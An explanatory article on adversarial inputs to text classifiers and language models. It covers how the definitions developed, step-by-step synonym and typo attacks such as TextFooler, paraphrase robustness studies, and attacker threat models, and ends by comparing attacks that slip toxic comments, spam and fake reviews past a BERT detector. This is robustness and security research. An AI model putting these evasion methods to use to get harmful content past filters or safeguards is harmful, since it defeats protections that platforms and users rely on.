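# Adversarial Inputs Beyond Paraphrases and Small Edits: Attacks on Language Models That Rewrite the Text

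## What is an adversarial input, and must it start from a real one?

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has designed to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. The model might filter spam, recognise road signs or answer questions in a chat window. These inputs matter for security because spammers and fraudsters look for them. They also matter for safety more broadly, because a model with an excellent average score can still fail badly on inputs its developers never thought to test.

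In most early research on text attacks, researchers took an existing sentence that the model handled correctly, changed a few letters or words, and checked whether the output changed. Real attackers can also add text, delete it or write something new. Whether the result counts as an adversarial input depends on which of two definitions one uses.

Suppose a website uses a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and the model correctly sorts this one as negative: "Not worth the price of a ticket." Somebody who wants a bad review to pass as a good one could try four things (the texts are invented, and there is no reason to think they would fool a real model):

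- Misspell a word: "Not worth the price of a tikcet."
- Paraphrase the review: "Save your money and skip this one."
- Add a sentence: "Not worth the price of a ticket. My sister saw it in Leeds on a Tuesday."
- Write a new review: "I have sat through airport delays with better pacing."

A human reader would call all four negative, so a model that answers "positive" to any of them has made a mistake. The misspelling and the paraphrase keep the original review's label because they keep its meaning. The airport review has no original, so somebody has to read it and decide. The added sentence doesn't affect the label here, but "I loved it anyway" would have made the label unclear.

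A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and the category it assigns is a label. The true label is the one careful human judges would give. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many classifiers also compute a confidence score for each label. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a photograph scored "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". The gradient measures how those scores would change if the input changed slightly. An attacker who can compute it knows how to change the airplane picture to raise the "cat" score.

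White-box attackers have access to the model's internals, including the gradient, while black-box attackers see only its outputs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complained that papers use "black box" for different amounts of access, and asked authors to state how much access the attacker has. Hiding the gradient gives a model only limited protection, since an attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the real target.

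Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder trying to get past face recognition at a secure building needs a targeted attack, because the system has to mistake the intruder for someone with access. The distinction hardly matters for the film reviews, because a negative review has only one possible wrong label.

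### Two definitions

The narrow definition begins with an original input x that has true label y and that the model labels correctly. An adversarial input is then any x′ for which

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

f is the model, so f(x′) is the label it gives to x′. The function d measures the distance between x and x′. For images, this might be the largest change to any single pixel, and for text, the number of words that differ. ε (epsilon) is the limit on that distance. The change from x to x′ is called a perturbation.

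The broad definition has fewer parts. An adversarial input is any x for which

f(x) ≠ o(x).

The function o, short for "oracle", gives the true label, which in practice means human judgement. The definition no longer includes the original input, the distance or the limit.

The two definitions differ in where the correct answer comes from. Under the narrow definition, nobody needs to look at x′. Annotators labelled x when they built the dataset, and the researcher reuses their label y for x′, assuming that a change no bigger than ε cannot have altered it. Goodfellow presents this as a way to save labour, since researchers would like to test a classifier on arbitrary inputs but paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. He argues that ε should be as large as possible while still preserving the label, so that the test covers as many inputs as it can. He considers it a misconception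 that ε should be small so that humans will not notice the change.

But a borrowed label can be wrong. Replacing one word of the original review gives "Well worth the price of a ticket," which is as far from the original, counted in words, as the misspelling was. A model that now answers "positive" is right, but the case meets both conditions in the narrow formula, so the model would be counted as fooled.

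*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) closes this gap by also requiring that o(x′) = o(x), meaning that the change preserves the true label. Every adversarial input in the narrow sense is then also one in the broad sense. However, checking this condition requires a judge, and the distance limit was meant to make a judge unnecessary.

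The narrow definition makes scoring easy. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to a software library for attacking text models, describes a run on 200 film reviews using an attack that makes typo-like edits. The classifier got 43 of the unedited reviews wrong, and the software skipped those because there was no correct answer to overturn. The attack flipped the classifier's answer on 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The software can calculate that rate without a person reading any of the altered reviews, but the rate is accurate only if the edits don't change the correct labels.

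### How the term widened

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace the focus on small changes to 2013 work on image recognition by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Szegedy's group started with images that a leading classifier labelled correctly, then used the gradient to search for a slight change to the pixels that would alter its answer. The two images typically looked identical to a human. Such a slight change could not turn one kind of object into another, so the new answer had to be a mistake. The group called the altered images "adversarial examples", a name Goodfellow says he coined while helping to write the paper.

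*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) still followed the first usage, describing these inputs as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations to examples from the dataset". The OpenAI post, which Goodfellow co-wrote two years later, no longer required a small change or an example from a dataset. It defined an adversarial example as any input "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopted this wording in 2018, while observing that the literature had no consistent definition. In their view, the defining feature is that an adversary supplied the input. They then asked which real attackers would have to limit themselves to small changes, and sorted attackers by the constraints they face.

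Goodfellow's 2018 example of the wider sense is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag. He deliberately looked for a strange setting for an ordinary object instead of altering an existing picture, and a state-of-the-art vision model tagged the photograph only as "material".

Goodfellow's wording differs slightly from the broad formula in two ways. First, it depends on the attacker's intent, so a failed attempt still counts. He wants this because researchers need to report an error rate on adversarial examples, and that rate would be 100% by definition if only successful attacks qualified. The formula f(x) ≠ o(x) covers successful attacks but not failed ones, and it also covers ordinary mistakes that no attacker caused. Second, Goodfellow measures errors against correct behaviour. He treats human judgement as only the best available approximation to it, because people fall for optical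 illusions too. This distinction matters less for a film review, where it is hard to say what "negative" could mean beyond what careful readers would take it to mean.

### Images made from scratch

Song and colleagues named the wider class *unrestricted adversarial examples* and showed how to produce them in bulk. Their motivating example is a stop sign. An attacker limited to perturbations can put stickers or graffiti on an existing sign, but a more ambitious one could make a new sign, with a different font or a smaller size, that drivers would still recognise and the classifier would not.

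Their method uses a generative model, g(z, y), which turns a list of random numbers z and a chosen label y into a picture. Given the label 3, for example, it draws a 3, and z determines the details of the handwriting. The attack searches over z for a picture that the target classifier gets wrong. The search balances raising the target's score for a wrong label, staying near a random starting z so that the results vary, and keeping a second classifier confident that the picture still shows the intended digit.

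The generated picture may not show the intended class, and there is no original whose label could be reused. So Song and colleagues sent each picture to five crowd workers, who could also answer that it belonged to no class, and took the majority vote as the true label. To check the workers, they ran the same procedure on ordinary images of digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

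One of the classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked had a mathematical guarantee that perturbations of up to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. They report a success rate of 88.8% against this classifier. The classifier was wrong about every picture in the test, because the search kept going until it was, and the 88.8% is the share of pictures in which crowd workers saw the digit that the attack had intended. For the digit 1, the share was only 57.3%. Once an attack can generate inputs freely, the limiting factor may be whether the inputs are what they are meant to be. Song and colleagues stress that the result does not break the guarantee, which covered only small perturbations.

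Song and colleagues tested a larger ε against a second classifier with the same type of guarantee. At ε = 0.31, an ordinary perturbation attack did about as well as theirs (86.0% against 86.6%), but its images were easier to spot. When annotators saw an attack image beside an untouched one, they picked out the perturbed image 92.9% of the time and the generated image 76.8% of the time.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) used the same name at about the same time for a proposed contest. Defenders would submit classifiers that told birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any image. Because an image didn't need to resemble one with a known label, a panel of human judges would label it. An attack would count only if the judges all agreed on whether it showed a bird or a bicycle and the classifier confidently gave the other answer.

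Even "unrestricted" has since acquired a second sense. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) uses it for large, visible changes to an existing image, so an attack in this sense still starts from an original input.

### Two meanings in circulation

This history can confuse even people who know the field. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to train a classifier that detects injuries in fiction, partly on passages that people had written to get past it. The paper states that it allows adversarial examples "in an unrestricted space", and cites Brown and colleagues for the idea. Yet one reader commented online that after a couple of hours with the paper and its blog posts, the word "adversarial" still made them think of small changes to an input. Several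 times they stopped, thinking that adversarial examples do not work that way, before remembering that the paper used a different definition. Another commenter replied that the term had never been as specific as the machine learning literature made it seem.

It is reasonable to assume that an adversarial input starts from a real one, because much of the literature on language models still uses the term in this narrow sense. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) aims to alter exam questions so that a chosen model, which answered the original correctly, gets the new version wrong. The method keeps the original answer key and requires several other models to go on giving the original answer, which is at least indirect evidence that the key is still correct. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) formalises attacks using a neighbourhood of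 size ε around an original input x. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses both the broad and narrow senses within a few lines. It first describes an adversarial example as any text crafted to mislead a language model, then narrows this to perturbed sentences that keep their original meaning.

Attacks on large language models, however, almost never bound the input, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. They explain why using jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards to produce harmful content. A model should never produce harmful content, whatever the input, so keeping a jailbreak close to some original prompt serves no purpose. But an image classifier's correct answer depends on the image. Swapping a cat for a dog changes the right label, so it is not an interesting attack, and researchers needed a distance limit to rule such swaps out.

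The judge must also decide whether the output is harmful instead of labelling the input, and Rando and colleagues argue that harmfulness is harder to define than the input's label. Researchers also don't learn something new from every input that draws out harmful text. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains the harmful text and an instruction to repeat it.

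## Why did early attacks on text keep to typos, synonyms and paraphrases?

Most early attacks on text targeted systems that classified or translated it, where the correct output depends on what the text says. Researchers therefore allowed only edits that seemed too slight to change the meaning, such as a typo, a synonym or a rewording. Jailbreaks may not need such a limit on the input.

### The case for small edits

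The idea of a small change came from image research, where a pixel can get slightly brighter without anyone noticing. It fits text less well, because any change to a letter produces a different letter, which readers can see. Jin, Jin and colleagues replaced the requirement that changes be invisible with three others in *TextFool*, a 2019 draft of an attack they later published as TextFooler. People should still give the altered text the same label, it should mean the same as the original, and it should read as natural, grammatical English. They criticised earlier attacks that misspelled words for failing the third requirement.

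So a "small" change to text came to mean either one that alters very few letters, such as a typo, or one that is supposed to keep the meaning though it may alter many letters, such as a synonym or paraphrase. Both kinds of attack test for what researchers call oversensitivity, where the model changes its output although the meaning of the text has not changed.

The formal definition stayed short. For Jin and colleagues, an adversarial text x′ must satisfy

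f(x′) ≠ f(x) and S(x′, x) ≥ ε.

S scores how similar the two texts are, so ε is now a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance. In practice, another program computes S by turning each text into a long list of numbers and measuring how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Researchers later tested whether edits that pass such checks keep the meaning.

A program could therefore run and score the whole attack, reusing the dataset's existing labels. Jin and colleagues attacked three models on each of seven datasets, with up to 1,000 texts per dataset, but asked human judges to look at altered versions of only 200 texts.

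Automatic scoring also made it possible, in principle, to compare attacks. Jin and colleagues complained that fair comparison was impossible because almost every earlier group had trained its own target models and picked its own test samples. They planned to release their models, samples and results. For every test, they also reported the model's accuracy under attack, the share of words changed, the similarity score, and the number of times the attack queried the model.

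The last reason is that people often make typing mistakes, and a translation tool or chatbot that fails on them is a worse product even when no one is attacking it.

### Translating text full of errors

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested how well translation systems cope with spelling errors when translating TED talk transcripts from French, German and Czech into English.

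Of the three systems, char2char reads and writes single characters, Nematus works with pieces of words, and charCNN treats each word as a unit but builds its representation from its letters. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN themselves for all three languages and used existing German and Czech versions of the other two. All three systems could make some use of spelling, which helps with rare words, so one might have expected them to treat "nosie" much like "noise".

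Belinkov and Bisk made four kinds of artificial error, which they call synthetic noise:

- **Swap:** two neighbouring letters inside the word change places, so "noise" becomes "nosie".
- **Middle scramble:** every letter except the first and last moves at random, giving "nisoe".
- **Full scramble:** all the letters move at random, giving "iones".
- **Keyboard typo:** one letter becomes a neighbouring key, giving "noide".

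The first two leave words of fewer than four letters alone, while the other two apply to every word.

They also collected real errors that people had made. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history, the German from Wikipedia revisions and the writing of language learners, and the Czech from essays by non-native speakers. They listed the wrong forms of each word in a table, then replaced every word in the talks that had an entry, choosing at random when there were several wrong forms.

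They measured the damage with BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. BLEU counts how many runs of up to four words appear in both the machine's translation and a human one, and penalises translations that are too short. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but good translations usually score well below 100 because there are many ways to word the same sentence.

The German results were:

| System | Clean text | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
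|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

The middle scramble did similar damage to the swap. In French, it took charCNN from 42.54 to 9.71, against 10.52 for swaps.

Belinkov and Bisk compared the systems with a person using a German version of a well-known internet joke, a scrambled sentence claiming that readers only need the first and last letters of a word to be in place. A native German speaker who had never seen the joke translated it without trouble. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output, and charCNN produced a translation about "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". The comparison used only one person and one sentence, but few readers would doubt the result.

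The size of the drop in the table depends heavily on how much of the text Belinkov and Bisk changed. The natural errors replaced about 40% of the German words, and the synthetic ones changed nearly every word they could be applied to. The edits were small within each word, but the text as a whole changed a great deal. Because the natural errors left most of the words alone, the table doesn't show that they are less harmful than swaps.

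Lighter noise does much less harm. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tested a newer kind of system on German talks from the same collection with varying numbers of natural errors. It scored 34.20 on clean text, 32.73 with errors in 2.4% of words, 27.93 with errors in 9.7%, and 12.49 with errors in 39%. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts are misspelled. At about that rate, the 2019 system lost one and a half points.

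These errors also may not count as attacks. Belinkov and Bisk call their noisy texts adversarial examples, but they chose the errors at random, without checking which ones would confuse the systems. Their scores measure how well the systems handle very bad typing. An attacker would look for the few errors that do the most damage, and a test with random errors can easily miss those.

### Spell-checkers and training on noise

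Running misspelled text through a spell-checker recovered only part of the lost translation quality in German and French, and none in Czech, when Belinkov and Bisk tested it on Google Translate. They translated texts containing natural errors, then ran the texts through Google's spell-checker, accepting its first suggestion every time, and translated them again. The errors had lowered the German score from 38.7 to 18.6, and correction raised it to 25.0. The French score had fallen from 43.3 to 16.7 and recovered to 21.4. In Czech, correction lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2. Czech words have many possible endings, and the spell-checker often offered a long list of them.

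Belinkov and Bisk then retrained charCNN on noisy text, paired with the correct translations. These are some of its German scores:

| Training text | Clean text | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
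| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Mix of these three kinds of noise | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on one kind of error almost completely fixed the system's trouble with that kind. It also helped with related errors, so a system trained on full scrambles could handle swaps. But it helped little with other kinds, and training on artificial noise did not prepare the system for natural errors. Only training on the mix worked for every kind of error, and it lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points.

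Even the system trained on the mix had an advantage on the natural errors, because Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same table. It had already seen some of the exact misspellings in the test. Real users will also make mistakes that aren't in the table.

Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the natural errors in German to see why synthetic noise had prepared models so poorly for them. About a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out a letter. None of their four kinds of synthetic noise produced either kind of error.

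Karpukhin and colleagues followed this up by training on text with missing, extra, swapped and randomly substituted letters, leaving 60% of the words untouched. With natural errors in 39% of the German words, the score rose from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors, while the score on clean text fell by less than a point. Missing letters mattered most, and without them in training the score dropped back to 14.96. So artificial noise can help with real typos if it resembles them closely enough. It made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where slang, new words and unusual grammar are a bigger problem than spelling.

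### How a synonym attack searches

In a synonym attack, the attacker chooses edits based on how the model responds. Jin and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who can send the model as many texts as needed and read its confidence scores.

An attack has to limit its search, because a 20-word review with ten possible substitutes for each word has more than 10²⁰ versions. Jin and colleagues' method changes one word at a time, starting with the words that matter most to the model's prediction.

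First, it ranks the words. The program replaces each word w in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and measures how far the score for the correct label falls:

importance of w = f_y(x) − f_y(x without w).

Here f_y is the model's confidence in the correct label y. If hiding the word changes the model's answer, the program also adds the increase in the new answer's score. It skips very common words such as "the" and "in" because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

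Next, it takes the most important word and looks for substitutes:

1. It lists the words closest in meaning, using a collection of word representations that other researchers had built to identify synonyms.
2. It keeps only those with the same part of speech, so that a noun replaces a noun.
3. It puts each one into the text, and drops any that push the similarity score S below the limit.
4. It sends the remaining versions to the model.

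If any versions change the model's answer, the program picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowered the correct label's score the most, if any did, and goes on to the next word. If it runs out of words, the attack fails.

Suppose the model is 92% confident that the review from earlier, "Not worth the price of a ticket", is negative (all scores here are invented). Hiding "worth" lowers this to 70%, hiding "price" to 82%, and hiding "ticket" to 90%, so the program starts with "worth". It swaps in the best substitute, "deserving", which lowers the score to 61%. It then changes "price" to "cost", which lowers the score to 45%, and the model now answers "positive". The result, "Not deserving the cost of a ticket", is clumsy, but a human reader would still call it negative.

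This worked very well on the models of the time. One target was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that was then among the strongest available. Changing 16.7% of the words in short film reviews cut its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On longer reviews, changing only 5.1% of the words, or about 11 words in a review of average length, cut the accuracy of an older type of model from 89.8% to 0.3%. Human judges gave the altered short reviews 3.31 out of 5 for grammar.

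The attack needed an average of 166 queries against BERT for a short review and 1,134 for a long one. It also needed the model's confidence scores, which show whether a substitution has helped even if the label has not yet changed. A website that shows only the final label, or limits how often users can query it, would make this version of the attack much harder.

### How paraphrase attacks differ

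A paraphrase attack rewrites a whole sentence. It can reorder words, restructure a statement or replace a phrase with a single word, which word-by-word substitution cannot do. Typically, a second language model writes several rewordings, a filter removes those that seem to have changed the meaning, and the attacker keeps any that the target gets wrong.

A faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original, so counting changed words is of little use, and only the check for meaning can ensure that the label is still correct. The attacker also has less control, because the simplest paraphrase attack just generates more sentences and tries them, whereas a synonym attack can build on each swap that slightly lowers the model's score for the correct label.

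In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carefully checked that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, reword questions from four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since that would hardly test anything. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information. A separate model checked that the original and the reworded version logically implied each other, because a paraphrase that has lost a condition will pass in one direction only. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them asked the same thing, depending on the test.

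They did not choose the rewordings to make models fail, so this was not an attack. It would become one if somebody kept only the rewordings that caused failures.

### How newer models cope with typos

The scores from 2017 are out of date. Peters and Martins repeated the letter-swapping test in 2024 with larger translation systems and with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. They used a different score, COMET, in which a trained model rates how well a translation matches the source and a human reference. On clean German, a conventional translation system scored 88.24 and GPT-3.5 scored 89.64. They estimated that swapping two letters in every word would lower the conventional system's score by about 66 points and GPT-3.5's by about 4. None of the open models they tested had special training to handle errors.

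Two multilingual systems of similar size (1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters) reacted very differently to the same errors, so size alone does not explain the improvement. Peters and Martins left the cause open. Later models came even closer to coping with errors as well as the human translator in the 2017 test. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 handled misspellings almost as well as human readers.

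Typos still do some harm, although studies disagree about how much. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages. Its program imitates real typing by using each language's keyboard layout and making more mistakes in longer words. It leaves numbers unchanged, because a typo in a number could change the right answer. With typos in 10% of the words, the largest instruction-tuned model in Google's Gemma family lost 3.7% of its average score and the smallest lost 9.9%. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest and smallest both lost 5.7%. Scores fell more in mathematics than in simpler classification tasks. Typos did not lower the Gemma models' scores in English, but lowered them by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian.

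The kind of typo made a big difference. In one comparison, a Gemma model solved 42.7% of a set of school mathematics problems when 40% of the words contained realistic typos, but 26.0% when the same number of typos were placed without regard to the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen many real typos in training. If so, tests with random errors make models look more fragile than they are for ordinary users, though an attacker is free to use the unusual errors.

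*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found even smaller losses in French. The researchers removed accents and apostrophes or added keyboard typos, changing up to about 10% of the words while protecting numbers. Two language models screened every altered question, and human reviewers checked a sample. Across six open models, accuracy fell by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points.

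Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, got a much worse result with a much stronger model. They put errors into 10% of the words in four English tests and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard typos and to 85.8% with swapped letters. Extended reasoning seemed to make the drop from keyboard typos larger, with accuracy falling from 90.5% to 75.8%.

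These figures warrant caution. Zhu and colleagues used only 100 questions per test for GPT-5.4, and the two modes' scores differed by 22 questions out of 400. Their program could also alter numbers. If a typo turns "48 apples" into "84 apples", a model that answers the new question correctly gets no credit. In a separate analysis of mathematics problems that four smaller models had solved on clean text, an error in a number led to a wrong answer 77% of the time, against 33% when the errors hit only ordinary words. Some of the answers marked wrong after a number changed may have been right for the altered problem.

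Altered numbers don't explain all of the damage, however. One of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 89.2% to 72.5% on a test of physical common sense, which requires little arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to how models split text into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelling can break it into fragments that the model has rarely seen. When they replaced words with others that sound the same, which leaves whole words in place, a larger open model still solved 93% of mathematics problems, compared with 95% on clean text and 79% with swapped letters.

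Very hard tests can hide the effect of typos, because a model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose. *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear effect of typos on small open models answering GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Spell-checking is still an unreliable remedy for typos. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on one reading test. With swapped letters it lowered accuracy further, because it often replaced the misspelled word with a different real word. In translation, Peters and Martins found that correction helped conventional systems a great deal but slightly hurt GPT-3.5. In *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025), however, cleaning up noisy text in Hausa, a West African language, improved translations by all four systems tested, including Google Translate and GPT-5.1.

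### How newer models cope with paraphrases

Rewording a question usually has little effect on a model's average score, but it can change many individual answers. When Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, average accuracy typically fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all the wordings. Some of this drop may come from changes in meaning, since 2% to 8% of the checked paraphrases did not ask quite the same thing.

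The individual answers were less stable. On one test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings. Yet for 30.8% of the questions, its grade changed with the wording, for example from right to wrong or from right to declining to answer. The researchers had turned off the randomness in how the models choose words, so the differences came from the wording. A single bad paraphrase can make a model look inconsistent, but the conclusions held when the researchers repeated the analysis with stricter checks.

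Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found much the same with 34 mostly older models and multiple-choice questions. They asked each question in six wordings, and on average the models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions. Most models also scored lower on the rewordings than on the originals, possibly because they had seen the originals during training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the original wording was good enough for comparing them. However, Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so some answers may have changed because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

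The average score is a reasonable guide to how often a model will be wrong for an ordinary user, but an attacker can try several wordings and needs only one that the model gets wrong. Faghih and colleagues therefore also count the questions that a model gets right in every wording, which is a better measure of how it would perform under attack. Even that count is optimistic, because it covers only the handful of paraphrases in the test, and nobody chose those to make the model fail.

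## What changes when the attacker may write anything?

When an attack no longer has to stay close to an original input, researchers need another way to decide which attacks matter. Gilmer and colleagues start from what the attacker wants and who else will see the input. They describe five sets of rules that an attacker might face.

### Five rules for attackers

- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an existing input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. In text, this mostly means swapping a letter for one from another alphabet that looks the same on screen.
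- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker receives an existing input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. Someone reposting a leaked chapter of a novel past a piracy filter could misspell words or put filler between paragraphs. Readers who want the chapter will put up with that.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that a human would take for a real input. A pupil who wants a high mark from an automatic essay grader, and knows that a teacher will glance at the page, can write whatever looks like an honest attempt.
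- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain kind of content. A spammer can word an advertisement in any way, but it still has to advertise the product.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all. If no teacher looks at the essays, the pupil can hand in a page of nonsense.

Apart from the spammer, these text examples are hypothetical. Gilmer and colleagues write mostly about images, sound and software. Their equivalent of the leaked chapter is a pirated broadcast of a boxing match, whose viewers don't mind odd cropping.

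The rules differ most in who chooses the starting point. Under the two perturbation rules, the attacker gets a random example of what the model normally sees and has to make the attack work on that example. Under the other three, attackers can pick their own starting point or do without one. Suppose an attack works on 5% of messages. Someone who needs to get one particular message past a filter will probably fail, but a spammer with a hundred versions of the same advertisement needs only one that works and can then send it to everybody.

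Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps attackers deny what they did or keep an attack going for longer, but if a subtle change fails, they can make a more obvious one or start from a different input. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who is given a random image and may alter it only slightly. These papers only occasionally mentioned a real-world example. Perhaps the most common was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car, though Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier and works every time.

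Their search was informal and dates from 2018. One possible exception in text is the earlier idea of altering exam questions so that a chosen model does badly. Anyone using this to discredit a rival's model would need the changes to go unnoticed. But unless somebody compared the questions with the originals, the edits would only have to look innocent.

### Simple tricks against academic attacks

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) say in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that research on text had the same problem. They observe that researchers use adversarial texts for four purposes: exposing security problems, testing models on unusual inputs, explaining models' decisions and providing extra training data. Small, natural-looking edits make sense for training data, but somebody trying to get abuse past a filter has little reason to keep edits small or natural-looking.

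Chen and colleagues therefore ranked the goals of a real attacker. They gave first priority to fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning, and using few queries and little computing power. They ranked small changes and good grammar second, although they note that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. They also assumed that attackers see the detector's decision but not its confidence score, and may know nothing about language technology.

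To test attacks under these conditions, they assembled Advbench, ten datasets covering five tasks that real attackers might care about. They also wrote a simple attack called ROCKET, based partly on messages that real users had altered to get past filters. It makes random letter-level edits and adds unrelated words until the detector changes its answer or the attack reaches its limit.

They compared ROCKET with five academic attacks, using BERT as the detector throughout. The table shows three of them. TextFooler is the synonym attack described earlier, BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest replacement words, and DeepWordBug edits letters (the results are for the stronger of its two settings). Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

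| Dataset and what BERT had to detect | ROCKET | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN: satire, hoaxes and propaganda | 7.2% (300) | 7.0% (3,967) | 0.2% (287) | 0.4% (1,294) |
| SATNews: satirical news | 4.4% (324) | 30.6% (5,102) | 1.9% (431) | 2.9% (1,889) |
| Amazon-LB: unverified product reviews | 38.7% (219) | 43.0% (1,625) | 12.4% (162) | 9.0% (740) |
| CGFake: computer-generated reviews | 97.2% (37) | 94.6% (401) | 68.8% (75) | 18.2% (360) |
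| HSOL: hateful or offensive tweets | 72.4% (19) | 56.8% (139) | 85.4% (22) | 10.4% (78) |
| Jigsaw2018: toxic comments | 64.2% (79) | 40.4% (451) | 57.6% (46) | 12.5% (202) |
| Enron: spam | 6.5% (57) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.0% (182) | 0.1% (682) |
| SpamAssassin: spam | 1.1% (60) | 2.2% (4,336) | 0.0% (264) | 0.2% (962) |
| EDENCE: sensitive information | 84.5% (21) | 90.3% (141) | 79.9% (27) | 23.9% (95) |
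| FAS: sensitive information | 82.0% (53) | 92.4% (306) | 77.6% (40) | 17.4% (131) |

ROCKET had the highest success rate on four of the ten datasets and needed the fewest queries on six. BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on five, but often used at least ten times as many queries. TextFooler's success rate never exceeded 24%, though it had been very effective against BERT on film reviews. Chen and colleagues attribute the academic attacks' poor results partly to the loss of the confidence scores that normally guide their search.

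BERT-Attack's success rates also look better than they should. Chen and colleagues asked three people to rate, from 0 to 2, how well altered texts had kept their harmful meaning. The study used 100 texts per attack for each of two tasks. On toxic comments, ROCKET averaged 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35, which means at least 65 of BERT-Attack's 100 comments scored zero. The attack had removed the abuse from those comments, so letting them through a filter was the correct result. On fake and unverified reviews, ROCKET averaged 1.78 and BERT-Attack 0.45.

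Nearly every attack failed on LUN and the two spam datasets. Text length fits the results better than BERT's accuracy does. ROCKET succeeded at most 7.2% of the time on the four datasets whose texts average more than 300 words, and at least 38.7% of the time on the other six. BERT was over 99% accurate on LUN and both spam datasets, but it was also 99.1% accurate on CGFake, where ROCKET succeeded 97.2% of the time.

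Chen and colleagues dropped the requirement that changes be small, but every attack in the comparison, including ROCKET, still started from an existing message and tried to get that message past the filter. A real spammer could write a different advertisement instead, so the attacks' failures don't show that BERT is a safe spam filter.

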